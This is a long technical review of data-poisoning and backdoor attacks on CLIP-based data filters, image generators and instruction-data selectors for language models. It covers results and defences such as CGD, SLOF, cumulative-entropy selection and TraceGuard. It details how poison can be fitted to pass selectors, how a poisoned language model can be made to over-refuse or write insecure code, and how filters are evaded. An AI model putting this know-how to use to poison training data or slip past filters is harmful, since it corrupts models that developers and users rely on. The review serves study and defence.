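The attack requires poisoning a large share of the training images. The logo appeared in 10.5% of generated images when a quarter of the training images contained it, 25.6% when half did, and 45.0% when all did. An attacker could not poison that much of a web crawl, but could easily do so in a small dataset they assemble themselves. A version that ties the logo to the phrase "4K, high quality" needs far less poisoned data, and reached 45.5% with 5% of the data poisoned.

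Doubling the share of poison from 25% to 50% more than doubled the logo rate, so a selection step that doubled the share would presumably have the same effect.

### Pictures that get the wrong caption

Many developers of image generators no longer train on alt-text. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 13 image generators and found that, since DALL-E 3 in August 2023, every developer that documented its training data had used a vision-language model to write captions. The new caption describes the picture and replaces whatever the attacker wrote, so this should defeat ordinary poison that pairs an image with a mismatched caption.

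Wu and colleagues' attack changes the picture instead. For example, a person still sees a statue but the captioning model describes a cat, so the developer's own pipeline produces the mismatched pair. The attack worked for 71% to 93% of the altered pictures, depending on the dataset and the captioning model.

They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 12,500 pairs, with 125 poisoned pairs for each of 25 concepts. When prompted for a poisoned concept, the model generated images that didn't show it 88% to 98% of the time, compared with 9% for a clean model. With 25 poisoned pairs per concept, the rate was 58%. In the main test, a quarter of the data was poisoned, an unrealistic share for a web crawl. But a smaller model trained from scratch on about 500,000 pairs, with 500 poisoned pairs per concept, failed 97% of the time.

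A poisoned image doesn't match its false caption, so a CLIP filter should catch the pair. A filter that Wu and colleagues set to discard 5% of clean pairs removed all the poisoned ones. They then altered the poisoned images so that they had a high CLIP score with their false captions. The same filter then removed only 6% of the poisoned pairs, barely more than discarding 5% of pairs at random would.

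This is the most direct evidence that an attacker can fit image-caption pairs to the CLIP score. The attacker in this test knew exactly which filter the developer used, which is a reasonable assumption for a public model. However, Wu and colleagues ran their filter tests only on the four concept pairs where the basic attack worked best, so the results may somewhat overstate the attack's success.

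The test can't show whether a filter would concentrate this poison, because discarding 5% of the data allows an enrichment factor of at most about 1.05. The effect of keeping only the top-scoring 30% would depend on the rest of the pool. If a captioning model has described every picture, the adapted pairs score about the same as clean ones, and the enrichment factor should be close to 1. In a raw crawl full of useless alt-text, the adapted pairs would rank much higher. About 78% of the *Backdooring Bias* pairs scored above 0.3. If a filter that kept 30% of the pool kept the same share of an attacker's pairs, the enrichment factor would be 2.6.

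### When the CLIP score chooses the caption

Wu and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the CLIP score selects part of the training data. For Nvidia's image generator SANA, several models caption each picture, and the pipeline favours captions with a higher CLIP score. Wu and colleagues imitated this with three captioning models and compared two settings:

| How the pipeline picks a caption | Altered pictures that get the false caption | Generated images that miss the poisoned concept |
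|---|---|---|
| Always the highest CLIP score | 99% | 84% |
| Mostly at random | 38% | 60% |

Selecting captions by score helped the attacker. An altered picture only has to fool one of the three models, because that model's false caption then scores highest and is selected over the correct captions from the other two.

This experiment includes the fitting, the selection and the training, but it uses the CLIP score only to choose among captions for the same picture. No pictures are filtered out by score, so the experiment has no equivalent of enrichment.

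Developers can try to clean the pictures first. JPEG compression stopped the basic attack completely, but a version designed to survive compression still worked on 89% of the pictures. A heavier method, which uses an image generator to remove small alterations, cut that success rate to 1.7%. It also damaged the clean pictures so much that the average CLIP score of their captions fell from 0.31 to 0.24, and more than a quarter of the dataset would then fail a cut-off of 0.2. Cleaning 50,000 pictures this way took over 26 days on one graphics card.

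### Attacks without access to the model

Keeping the filter's model private may not help much. For another version of their attack, Wu and colleagues altered pictures using eight public CLIP models, without access to the captioning model they wanted to fool. Captioning services from Microsoft and Google gave 42% and 45% of these pictures the intended false caption. The CLIP-score filter removed only 13% of the resulting poisoned samples, although this version of the attack wasn't specifically adapted to the filter.

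Image alterations made using public CLIP models also work on more capable systems. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues used a basic, decade-old technique to make production models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, misidentify people or miss explicit content. It worked in 22% to 100% of attempts, depending on the model and the task. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) reports that perturbations aimed at CLIP also affect large vision-language models.

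These attacks target a model in use, whereas a filter scores pictures before training. But a filter built on CLIP has the same weakness, and a filter that uses GPT-5.4 or a similar model to check captions may have it too. Success rates vary a lot. Wu and colleagues fooled the captioning model CogVLM only 19% of the time, which they attribute to its image encoder differing more from the public ones. An unusual encoder may therefore give a private filter some protection.

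### The untested case

No one appears to have published an experiment that tests the full attack on CLIP-based sample selection: fitting poisoned pairs to the score, adding them to a pool, filtering the pool with CLIP, and training a model on the pairs that remain. We can therefore only infer how much a CLIP filter can raise the proportion of these poisoned pairs in the training data, and how much more harm this does.

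SafeCLIP, a defence described in *Better Safe than Sorry* (2023), sorts image-caption pairs during training. It puts pairs whose image and caption vectors are very similar into a "safe" set, and the model learns to match images with captions only from that set. The captions from *ToxicTextCLIP* succeeded in 64% of attempts against this defence, compared with 25% for MM-Poison, which chooses its captions less carefully. Some of the *ToxicTextCLIP* captions evidently got past a selection based on similarity, which makes this attack fairly close to one on CLIP-based data selection.

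However, that selection uses the model being trained, not a finished CLIP model. In Li and colleagues' comparison, filtering by the plain CLIP score removed 94% of *ToxicTextCLIP*'s poison, so captions that pass one similarity measure can fail another.

An attacker could also try to corrupt the scorer, as Carlini and colleagues did with Stable Diffusion's safety filter, but that filter checks generated images and doesn't select training data.

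### The full attack on selectors of text

Ren and colleagues tested all the steps on data for language models. Developers often collect far more instruction data (example requests with answers) than they want to train on, then use an automatic selector to keep the most useful part. In the attack, which Ren and colleagues call **utility-hijacking**, a supplier adds harmful records to the pool. The supplier can score these records with a copy of the selector and submit versions that rank well, but can't change the selector, the clean data or the training, and can't see which records the selector kept.

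In the main tests, 9% to 10% of the pool was poisoned and the selector kept the top 15%. One type of poison was refusals to answer harmless requests. With IFD, a selector that favours difficult records, unadapted refusals had an enrichment factor of 1.21. Adapting them raised this to 6.07, close to the ceiling of 6.67. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the selected records refused 94% of harmless requests, while one trained on clean data refused none. Its score on a general ability test barely changed, so an ordinary benchmark wouldn't have revealed the problem.

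The jump from 0% to 94% overstates the effect of adapting the poison, because the 0% comes from clean data, not unadapted poison. More than half of the selected records were also poisoned, far more than anyone could expect in a web crawl.

A test with LESS, another selector, which picks records by their estimated influence on the model, isolates the effect of selection better. A model trained on the records LESS selected refused 19% of the time, compared with 1% for a model trained on an equally large random sample from the same pool.

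### Concentration or choice of poison?

A selector could worsen an attack by raising the share of poisoned records or by picking the most harmful ones. Ren and colleagues compared the two using a pool of 5,500 records, 500 of which contained false facts. IFD selected 825 records, 200 of them false. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on these records reduced its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by an average of 6.2 percentage points. Training on the whole pool reduced it by 3.4 points, which could have been due to chance.

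When the 200 false records that IFD had chosen were replaced with 200 random ones from the same 500, the model's accuracy on the main test was exactly the same. This was a single run, but it suggests that the false records IFD chose were no more harmful than random ones, and that any extra damage came from the higher share of false records.

The number of false records can't explain the difference, because the whole pool contained more of them and did less damage. By contrast, when Souly and colleagues planted trigger phrases in language models, they found that the number of poisoned documents mattered most. Clean data rarely contain an attacker's trigger phrase, so they do little to counteract it, but they may well counteract false facts. If the same is true of CLIP, enrichment would matter more for poison that competes with ordinary examples than for a backdoor with a rare trigger.

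### Why a safe selector may not stay safe

A selector's resistance depended on the type of poison. DEITA, which rates the quality of records, slightly diluted refusals (enrichment 0.93) but concentrated false facts (3.64). It also selected all 93 records with insecure code (6.67, the maximum enrichment). IFD concentrated refusals and false facts but selected none of the insecure code. LESS concentrated refusals (5.18) and removed nearly all the false facts (0.09).

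The insecure code had a large effect. After training on DEITA's selection, a model wrote insecure code in 56 of 90 tests in each of two runs and in 41 of 90 in a third, while models trained on clean data never did. Ren and colleagues tested records that weren't fitted to the selector only for the refusals, so it isn't clear how much of the other results comes from the fitting.

One proposed check takes little compute and no training: counting how many known poisoned records would score above the cut-off for the top 15% of clean data. In the six combinations of selector and poison tested, at least 59.6% of the poisoned records scored above it when the selector was vulnerable, and at most 0.8% when it was resistant. A dataset builder could run the same check on CLIP with samples from known attacks, but would learn little about a new attack, since each type of poison can behave differently.

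When selection kept the top 5% of the pool, the enrichment of false facts rose from 2.84 with the weakest scoring model to 7.04 with the strongest, so a better scoring model didn't make selection safer. Enrichment rose further, to 12.81, when the share of poison in the pool fell from 10% to 0.5%. This is partly because, at 10%, there were twice as many poisoned records as places to fill, so at most half of them could be selected. The higher figure is more relevant to web data, where poison is rare.

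The formula for enrichment applies to any selector, but these numbers don't carry over to CLIP, which measures something different. To raise the CLIP score of mismatched poison, an attacker has to make the caption fit the image better, which tends to remove the mismatch the attack relies on. Wu and colleagues avoided this by changing the image in ways people don't notice. This conflict hardly arises with plausible poison, so a CLIP filter is more likely to concentrate it than mismatched poison.

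### Other scores that attackers can raise

In active learning, a model selects unlabelled images for people to label, usually those it is least certain about. In *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025) added images with a faint trigger to the pool and made the model less certain about them. This was a clean-label attack, because people still labelled the images correctly. On CIFAR-10, with 0.5% of the pool poisoned, the share of poisoned images selected rose from 29.1% to 89.4%. Because the selection covered 10% of the pool, the enrichment factor rose from about 2.9 to 8.9, close to the maximum of 10.

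The backdoor's success rate rose from 29.7% to 43.7%, compared with about 16% under random selection. Getting more poisoned images past the selector could hardly have raised it further, because the backdoor was fairly weak and its success rate reached only 46.0% even when Zhi and colleagues forced every poisoned image into the first round of training.

The attacker needed the exact model that selected the data. Poisoned images made using a different model were selected no more often than random ones, because two models of similar accuracy can be uncertain about different images. This requirement protects a CLIP filter less, because the attacker usually has the exact model, and Wu and colleagues' results suggest that a high CLIP score carries over between models better than uncertainty does.

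Poisoning only high-scoring images can also weaken the attack. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) tests this with a defence that selects images using a measure of the model's uncertainty. When the attacker poisoned only the highest-ranked images, the backdoor became harder to learn and succeeded less often after ordinary training, but the defence also became slightly less effective.

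In *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores*, Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi (2025) altered images to increase a different score, which measures how much a model's ability to label an image depends on having trained on that image. Data markets could use such scores to set prices. In one CIFAR-10 test, ordinary images averaged 0.23 and ten altered images scored 0.43 higher, but the gain shrank to 0.09 with 1,000 altered images. The altered images look unnatural and carry no backdoor, so the experiment doesn't show whether an attacker could use the same image to increase this score and do harm.

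### Getting through by volume

An attacker doesn't need to fit poisoned data to a filter if enough of it gets through anyway. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often comments posted on other people's websites would end up in a language model's training data. They simulated the comments on stored copies of web pages rather than posting them online. About 3.4% of pages had a comment section, and text-extraction software kept 71.9% of the poisoned comments. Of the pages with those comments, 5.5% passed the filters for language and quality, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments.

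The filters therefore offered little specific protection against the poison. They mostly removed pages for other reasons, and a short comment has little effect on the score of a long page. Multiplying the three rates gives a 0.13% chance that a comment on a random page reaches the training data. At that rate, an attacker would have to comment on about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the dataset, the number that was enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

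Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training, much as developers of image generators replace alt-text. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims.

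## Backdoored labelled datasets under CLIP-guided selection

Yang and colleagues tested their selection method on random wrong labels and damaged images, but not on a backdoor. Their formulas suggest that the method would drop most poisoned images with a wrong label, but keep clean-label poison about as often as clean images, and sometimes more often. Experiments with a CLIP-based defence support the first two predictions. That defence also has to track how a model learns from the data to catch clean-label poison reliably.

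### What the two scores would do with poison

The method ranks images by SAS + α × SDS, where α equals the selection ratio. The outcomes below are reasoning from that formula, not measurements:

| Poisoned image | SAS | SDS | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat with a patch, labelled "goldfish" | Low | High | Dropped from small subsets, less certain in large ones |
| Unaltered cat, labelled "goldfish" | Low | High | The same |
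| Typical goldfish with a faint trigger | Almost unchanged | Low | Treated like any typical goldfish |
| Unusual goldfish with a faint trigger | Somewhat low | High | Favoured in large subsets |

The second row is a **clean-image** attack, in which the attacker changes only labels. To SAS, this looks like an ordinary labelling error.

A low SAS may not exclude a mislabelled image when the subset is large, because α then gives SDS more weight. In the earlier goldfish example, the cat came last when the method kept two or three of the five pictures. With the same invented scores and α = 0.9, the cat would get 0.91, above the typical goldfish's 0.89. Yang and colleagues tested wrong labels only when keeping 20% or 30% of the data, so their low error rates may not hold for subsets of 80% or 90%.

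A clean-label trigger on a goldfish image does not change SAS as long as CLIP still matches the image to the label "goldfish". A conspicuous trigger might lower the score a little, as fog or a covered patch does. A faint trigger would give the method no basis for treating the image differently from a clean one, so the enrichment factor should be close to 1.

The last row is the most worrying, because unusual images also make the strongest clean-label poison. *Wicked Oddities* (Ngoc-Hieu Nguyen et al., 2025) compared poisoning random images of a class with poisoning those that a pretrained model places far from their neighbours. On CIFAR-10, with a patch on 10% of the images in one class, the backdoor's success rate rose from 45.0% with random images to 91.7% with the unusual ones. On a traffic-sign dataset, it rose only from 5.8% to 10.9%.

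Their measure of isolation differs from SDS mainly in how it measures distance. Nguyen and colleagues use 1 minus the cosine, while SDS uses the ordinary distance between vectors. For vectors of length 1,

$$\|x-y\|^2=2\,(1-\cos(x,y))$$

so a pair that is far apart by one measure is also far apart by the other. The images that serve an attacker best would therefore tend to have a high SDS, although Nguyen and colleagues didn't use CLIP's vectors. Their lower SAS would partly offset this. With the invented goldfish scores, the unusual fish outranks the typical one only if the method keeps more than half of the data.

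SDS could also work against an attacker. If the trigger strongly affects CLIP's image vector, the poisoned images move closer together and become each other's neighbours. An attacker who poisons half of a CIFAR-10 class alters 2,500 images, and SDS usually uses the nearest 500. Each poisoned image could then have only close, poisoned neighbours, and so get a low SDS. Which effect is stronger depends on the trigger and can't be determined from the formula alone.

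### CLIP as a second opinion

CLIP has had a more direct test against backdoors in labelled data, though as part of a defence rather than a selection method. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, treat it as a weak but clean classifier. It makes many mistakes, but it never trained on the attacker's dataset. Their method, CGD, compares its predictions with those of a suspect model:

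1. Train an ordinary classifier on the suspect dataset. If the data contain a backdoor, this classifier will probably learn it.
2. For each image, take the probability p that CLIP's zero-shot classifier gives to the image's label, and compute −log p. This is 0.1 if p is 90% and 4.6 if p is 1%, so a high value means that the label doesn't seem to fit.
3. Compute the same quantity with the suspect classifier after five epochs. Here a very low value is suspicious, because models often learn a trigger faster than they learn what a goldfish looks like.
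4. Flag an image if it is in the highest 10% by CLIP's measure or the lowest 10% by the classifier's. Treat it as clean if it is outside the extreme 20% on both, and set the rest aside.
5. Train the suspect classifier further, so that it learns from the clean images, unlearns the labels of the flagged ones, and moves its predictions on those towards CLIP's.

(The paper gives the two thresholds in both orders, but only this order keeps the clean and flagged groups apart.)

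Xu and colleagues tested 11 attacks. They poisoned 5% of the images or, for clean-label attacks, apparently half of the target class. These are the averages on four datasets, in per cent:

| Dataset | Attack success before | Attack success after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.2 | 0.2 | 91.7 | 93.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.5 | 0.6 | 68.4 | 69.4 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 94.4 | 1.0 | 97.1 | 96.8 |
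| ImageNet subset | 86.4 | 0.1 | 54.9 | 54.6 |

On CIFAR-10, the three clean-label attacks succeeded 94% to 98% of the time before the defence and at most 0.1% afterwards. The success rate of the two clean-image attacks fell from 99% or more to 0.5% or less. The paper reports a largest accuracy loss of 0.3 points, but that is an average over attack types. Under clean-label attacks, accuracy fell by 3.7 points on the traffic-sign dataset and by 2.9 points on the ImageNet subset.

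For data selection, the most useful result comes from flagging images with only one of the two models. The table shows attack success after the defence, apparently on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

| Images flagged by | Wrong label, simple trigger | Wrong label, varying trigger | Clean label | Clean image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP only | 0.6 | 4.7 | 46.4 | 3.6 |
| Suspect model only | 1.0 | 57.7 | 1.3 | 38.7 |
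| Both | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

CLIP dealt well with every attack that involves a wrong label, but clean-label attacks still worked nearly half of the time. SAS would probably fail against clean-label attacks too, since it also checks only whether the label fits the image. The suspect model, by contrast, catches clean-label poison because the trigger is so easy to learn, but it misses many clean-image attacks, in which the training images contain nothing unusual.

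These success rates don't carry over directly to selection, because CGD repairs a model that has already learned the backdoor, whereas a selection method would train a new model on the clean group. The paper doesn't report that test. When Xu and colleagues only continued training on the clean group, without the other parts of step 5, attacks still succeeded 86.3% of the time on average. This could happen even if the clean group contained few poisoned samples, since a model can retain a backdoor when later training data doesn't include the trigger.

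The defence also depends on how well CLIP recognises the subject of the images. In tests on 17 datasets with three attacks each, the one clear failure was on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy there was 13.4%, barely better than guessing among ten digits, and one attack still succeeded every time. A CLIP model trained on LAION-2B classified 38.8% of the digits correctly, and with that model the same attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. On images of tumour tissue, using a medical version of CLIP similarly reduced attack success from 69.5% to 6.1%.

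### Selecting what a model is unsure about

Selection can also work as a defence without CLIP. *COLLIDER* (2022) describes an early version, in which training picks a new subset in each epoch that should contain only clean images. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, by Zhao and Wressnegger, starts from a simpler question, namely what ordinary selection methods do with a backdoored dataset. (A coreset is a small subset chosen to stand in for the whole.)

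In one experiment, the Blend attack poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10 by laying a faint picture of Hello Kitty over images and changing their labels. Less than 5% of the images selected by methods that pick those the model is uncertain about were poisoned, and the resulting models were about as accurate as one trained on clean data. But the amount of poison varied greatly between runs, and enough usually remained for the backdoor to work.

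Of the six uncertainty-based and loss-based methods in the main comparison, only EL2N, which selects the images with the largest prediction errors, kept attack success low, at 2% to 6%. But it failed against WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the image.

EL2N succeeds here even though it handles random wrong labels badly. In Yang and colleagues' test with a fifth of the labels wrong, 22% of the labels it selected were wrong, slightly more than in a random subset. EL2N keeps examples that are hard for a model to learn. Random wrong labels are hard to learn because they follow no pattern, whereas backdoored images share a trigger that predicts their label, so a model learns them quickly and EL2N drops them. A method's results with random label noise are therefore weak evidence of how it will handle a backdoor.

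Zhao and Wressnegger also tried k-Center Greedy, which chooses images so that no part of the dataset is far from a selected one. They found that covering the whole dataset this way makes it more likely that poisoned images are selected. SDS may carry a similar risk because it also favours images from sparse regions, though it scores them one at a time.

Their own criterion adds up a model's uncertainty over many epochs. If the model gives image $x_i$ the probability $p_t(c\mid x_i)$ for class c in epoch t, the score is

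$$\mathrm{CENT}(x_i)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{norm}\Big(-\sum_{c}p_t(c\mid x_i)\log p_t(c\mid x_i)\Big)$$

The inner sum is the entropy of the prediction. With two classes, it is 0.69 when the predicted probabilities are 50% and 50%, and 0.06 when they are 99% and 1%. The function "norm" rescales each epoch's values to run from 0 to 1. Predictions for triggered images soon reach low entropy and stay there, so their total across epochs remains low. A single epoch is less reliable, partly because the entropy for most clean images eventually falls too.

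The full defence trains for 10 warm-up epochs, which also determine how many images to keep, and then adds up entropy for 40 more. In each of those it partly unlearns the uncertain images, which widens the gap between them and the poison. Finally, it trains a new model on the highest-scoring images. On CIFAR-10 it kept 54% to 58% of the data. The eight attacks in the test had succeeded at least 95% of the time without a defence, and these five show the range of results:

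| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Poison in the selected set (%) | Attack success afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Blend | 0.00 | 0.8 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 0.00 | 0.9 |
| WaNet | 0.20 | 0.9 |
| Low Frequency (smooth trigger) | 0.19 | 3.0 |
| Adaptive Blend (designed to evade defences) | 0.54 | 5.7 |

Accuracy averaged 94.4%, the same as without a defence. Even in the worst case, poisoned images were about a ninth as common in the selected set as in the full dataset, and only about 150 remained. The defence weakened when the attacker gave half of the triggered images random labels, because the model's predictions for them were then less confident. One attack still succeeded 30% of the time, down from 71%.

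CLIP might help in that case, since most randomly labelled images don't match their labels. It could also remove ordinary labelling errors, which an uncertainty-based selector might keep. I have found no test of selecting data by both criteria together.

### When CLIP stops being an outsider

If the patch reliably comes with the label "goldfish", a model trained on the poisoned dataset soon learns to treat the patch as evidence of a goldfish. A selector that keeps images whose labels match that model's predictions would therefore keep the poisoned ones. CLIP learned what goldfish look like from other images, so it still recognises a patched cat as a cat.

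Yang and colleagues' method loses part of this advantage when it adapts CLIP to the dataset, because the adapters train on the same images and labels that the method then scores. For every patched cat labelled "goldfish", training pulls the image's vector towards that of the text "A photo of a goldfish". If the adapters learn to link the patch with the label, the poisoned samples' SAS rises.

The adapters let few random label errors through, even when 70% of CIFAR-100's labels were wrong. But those errors were spread over 100 classes, and the mislabelled images had no feature in common. Poisoning 5% of CIFAR-100 and giving all of those images one label would add about 2,500 images to a class of 500. Most of the examples for that class text would then be poisoned, and all the poisoned images would carry the trigger.

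Small adapters could still learn a trigger if it affects the image vector that CLIP's fixed encoder produces. A single linear layer between two vectors of 512 numbers has about 262,000 weights, which is plenty for detecting one recurring feature. *BadCLIP: Trigger-Aware Prompt Learning for Backdoor Attacks on CLIP* (2023, not the BadCLIP attack in Li and colleagues' comparison) shows that a small learned component can carry a backdoor while CLIP's own weights stay frozen. However, that attack requires control of the tuning itself, which someone who only poisons a dataset doesn't have.

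Fitting the adapters on one half of the dataset and scoring the other half wouldn't solve the problem, because the trigger would appear in both. Fitting them on a small set of checked images would be safer. A dataset builder could also compute SAS with and without the adapters and inspect the images whose scores rise most. Leaving the adapters out would reduce accuracy somewhat.

CLIP itself may also contain a backdoor, like the public model that, according to Huang and colleagues, had learned one from CC3M. Xu and colleagues tested their defence with deliberately backdoored CLIP models. Even when CLIP's trigger and target class matched the attacker's, the attack succeeded only 0.1% of the time after the defence. But they used a simple patch, which the suspect model can detect without CLIP. Selection by SAS has no such second check, so if CLIP had learned that the patch means "goldfish",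 images of cats with the patch would get a high SAS.

### The missing experiment

A direct test with Yang and colleagues' public code would be fairly simple. A researcher could poison CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in three ways: with wrong labels, with clean labels on random images, and with clean labels on isolated images. They could then run the selection at several ratios, measure the enrichment factor, and train new classifiers on the selected images to measure attack success. Comparing these with classifiers trained on random subsets of the same size would show how much of any change comes from having less data.

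Repeating the test without the adapters would show whether they learn the trigger. CIFAR-100 is the better dataset for this because poisoned images can outnumber clean ones in a class. Repeating the test without SDS would show whether the diversity score favours isolated poisoned images. Keeping about 60% of the images would suit this second comparison because SDS already has considerable weight at that ratio and enrichment can reach 1.67. At 90%, enrichment can't exceed 1.11, so even a strong preference for poison would be hard to detect.

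## Defences that look beyond a single pair's score

A CLIP filter scores each pair separately, so it usually misses poison whose image and text match. But an attack tends to need many samples that teach the model the same thing, which a defender may notice by comparing samples. Other defences check who supplied the data, require agreement between two selectors, or change the training so the model learns less from the poison. The most successful filter, TraceGuard, removed 98% of the poison in its developers' own comparison, but much less when they ran it with other encoders.

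### Images with distant neighbours

Huang and colleagues look for poison in the vectors of a CLIP model that has already trained on the suspect data. Such a model gives a trigger so much weight that it places triggered images in a region of their own, far from ordinary pictures. If poison is rare, a random batch will usually contain only one of these images, and its nearest neighbours will be clean images a long way off. The method has five steps:

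1. Train CLIP on the suspect dataset in the usual way.
2. For each image, draw a random batch of 2,048 pairs and compute the vectors of their images and captions.
3. Find the image's 16 nearest neighbours among those vectors, and note the distance to the 16th.
4. Divide this distance by the same distance for each neighbour, and average the results.
5. Remove the images with the highest averages and train a new model on the rest.

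The score in step 4 is the simplified local outlier factor (SLOF). For image q it is

$$\mathrm{SLOF}(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in \mathrm{NN}_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

where $d_k$ is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour. An image in an evenly crowded region scores about 1. If its 16th neighbour is 0.9 away, but each neighbour's own 16th neighbour is only 0.3 away, it scores 3.

Huang and colleagues measure accuracy as the chance that a poisoned sample scores higher than a clean one, so guessing would give 50%. On CC3M, with a ResNet-50 as the image encoder, SLOF scored between 97.1% and almost 100% on ten attacks. With a ViT-B/16, it scored between 71.5% and 98.5%, and did worst on clean-label poison. They suggest detecting poison with a ResNet-50 and then training any other model on the cleaned data.

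Discarding the most suspicious 10% of CC3M (by a close variant of SLOF) and retraining reduced the success rate of seven of nine attacks to below 1%, and of the other two to 10% and 15%. ImageNet accuracy fell by at most one point, partly because the filter also finds junk, such as placeholder pictures for images that are no longer available. It also found the accidental backdoor in CC3M, a birthday cake that appears 798 times with the same caption.

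Scoring the 2.3 million pairs that could be downloaded took 15 minutes on four A100 graphics cards, not counting step 1, which takes about 100 GPU-hours. The method therefore needs little extra compute for someone who has already trained a model on the data, but much more for someone who wants to clean the data first.

In the 2026 comparison by Li and colleagues, the same detector removed an average of only 7.4% of the poison, along with 3.8% of the clean data. It removed nothing in three of the 19 attacks. Against the patch backdoor, where it had been almost perfect in 2025, it did no better than random removal, discarding 4.8% of the poison and 5.0% of the clean pairs.

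Some of the 19 attacks are difficult for this method. Many use plausible poisoned samples, and a few poison a large share of the data. When Huang and colleagues poisoned 10% of CC3M, SLOF's accuracy dropped to 63%, probably because images containing the trigger became each other's neighbours. Using 256 neighbours instead of 16 restored the accuracy.

Neither reason explains the failure on the patch backdoor, which is conspicuous and needs little poison. The vectors may be the cause, because Li and colleagues used 100,000 pairs for this attack, and a model trained on so few pairs, or one that had not learned the backdoor, might not separate the triggered images from the rest. Rerunning the detector on both datasets with the same encoder would help settle whether they are.

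### How TraceGuard compares samples

TraceGuard, Li and colleagues' own filter, doesn't need a model trained on the suspect data. It starts from an argument about what poison has to achieve. Each training sample pushes the model's weights in some direction, and a few hundred poisoned samples can change a model only if their pushes add up instead of cancelling out. For one layer of a network, the agreement between the pushes $g_i$ and $g_j$ of two samples is

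$$\langle g_i,g_j\rangle=\langle h_i,h_j\rangle\,\langle\delta_i,\delta_j\rangle$$

where h is the vector that enters the layer and δ is the error signal at its output. Two samples reinforce each other if the model represents them similarly and their errors call for similar changes. Poisoned samples with a common target should have similar errors, so TraceGuard looks for unusual patterns of similarity in the dataset.

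The argument is about vectors inside the model under attack, but TraceGuard uses vectors from a pretrained CLIP model, OpenAI's ViT-B/32. Only experiments can show whether the pattern also appears in those vectors.

TraceGuard finds each sample's ten nearest neighbours by image and, separately, by text. One measure takes the image neighbours and averages the similarity between their captions and the sample's own:

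$$S_{x\to y}(i)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in N_x(i)}y_i\cdot y_j$$

If a photo of an aeroplane has a caption about sheep, its nearest images are mostly other aeroplanes, whose captions don't mention sheep, so the value is low. The reverse measure starts from the text neighbours and compares their images. There are four more:

- **Support gap:** how much closer the sample is to its neighbours in one space than in the other.
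- **Neighbour disagreement:** whether moving from image neighbours to their text neighbours leads to different samples than moving in the opposite order.
- **Phrase frequency:** the share of the dataset that contains the sample's most common phrase.
- **Deletion gain:** how much better the caption fits those of its image neighbours after TraceGuard deletes one phrase.

No single measure works for every attack. At a threshold that flags 5% of clean samples, neighbour disagreement detected 90% of Shadowcast's poisoned samples but only 9% of the Text-Guided Backdoor's. Phrase frequency detected all of the Text-Guided Backdoor's poisoned samples but only 2% of Shadowcast's.

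TraceGuard therefore combines the six measures into five rankings, and counts how many of them place a sample in the top 10%. It uses these counts to decide what to remove:

1. It picks a ranking whose top samples also do well in the others.
2. It tries cutting this ranking at fixed points between 1% and 70%. For each share p, it computes the contrast c, which is the average count above the cut minus the average count below it, and chooses the cut with the highest value of p(c − 2), provided that c is at least 1.
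3. It looks for phrases that recur among the selected samples but are rare in the whole dataset, and forms an alternative set from every sample that contains them. If there are none, it looks for a small group at the top of a ranking, followed by a sharp drop in the measured values.
4. It removes the alternative set with the largest contrast, or the original set if no alternative qualifies.

For example, a contrast of 3.7 at a 5% cut gives 0.085 in step 2, which beats the 0.07 from a contrast of 2.7 at a 10% cut. The last two steps can change the result greatly. For MP-Nav, they raised the share of poison removed from 5% to 100% and lowered the share of clean data removed from 20.1% to 4.4%.

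Across the 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed on average 98.4% of the poisoned samples and 5.4% of the clean data. The CLIP score removed 36.5% of the poisoned samples, and VDC removed 46.9%. After training on the data filtered by TraceGuard, 17 attacks each succeeded at most 10% of the time, although two of those had hardly worked without a defence. TokenSwap and ToxicTextCLIP succeeded more often.

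Which samples were removed mattered more than how many. In three training runs, the BadCLIP++ attack succeeded 4% of the time when TraceGuard chose the samples to remove, and 89% of the time when the same number were removed at random.

Performance on ordinary inputs fell by 19 points for Shadowcast and 14 for MP-Nav. It fell by about as much when Li and colleagues removed only the poisoned samples that TraceGuard detected and kept every clean one, so lost clean data wasn't the main cause.

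### Where TraceGuard fails

The defence's most serious weakness is its dependence on the encoder. Li and colleagues repeated all 19 tests with four other encoders and the same settings. Averaging their published figures gives a recall of 67% with CLIP's ResNet-50, 72% with ViT-B/16, 63% with an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 and 28% with SigLIP, a similar model trained with a different loss. Recall on MM-Poison, which the plain CLIP score catches easily, fell from 99.5% to below 9% with every alternative. The settings may happen to suit the default encoder, in which case 98.4% is too optimistic for new attacks.

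TraceGuard performed inconsistently against BadCLIP++. In the main comparison, it removed all the poison, about 0.3% of the data. In a separate test with resampled datasets, it removed none at any of the four poisoning rates below 5%, while discarding 10% of each dataset. At a 20% poisoning rate, it again removed all the poison and reduced attack success from 99% to 4%. Perhaps the resampled data led to a different choice of ranking, but a defender can't rely on a method this sensitive to the sample.

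Li and colleagues also tested attackers who know how TraceGuard works and vary the wording or adjust the images to look less suspicious. When the attackers varied the wording, TraceGuard still removed all the poison from BadCLIP++ and MP-Nav. Changing both text and images reduced recall on BadCLIP++ to 1% in some versions, but those versions succeeded only 8% to 9% of the time even without a filter. This fits the argument that poison needs a shared pattern to work.

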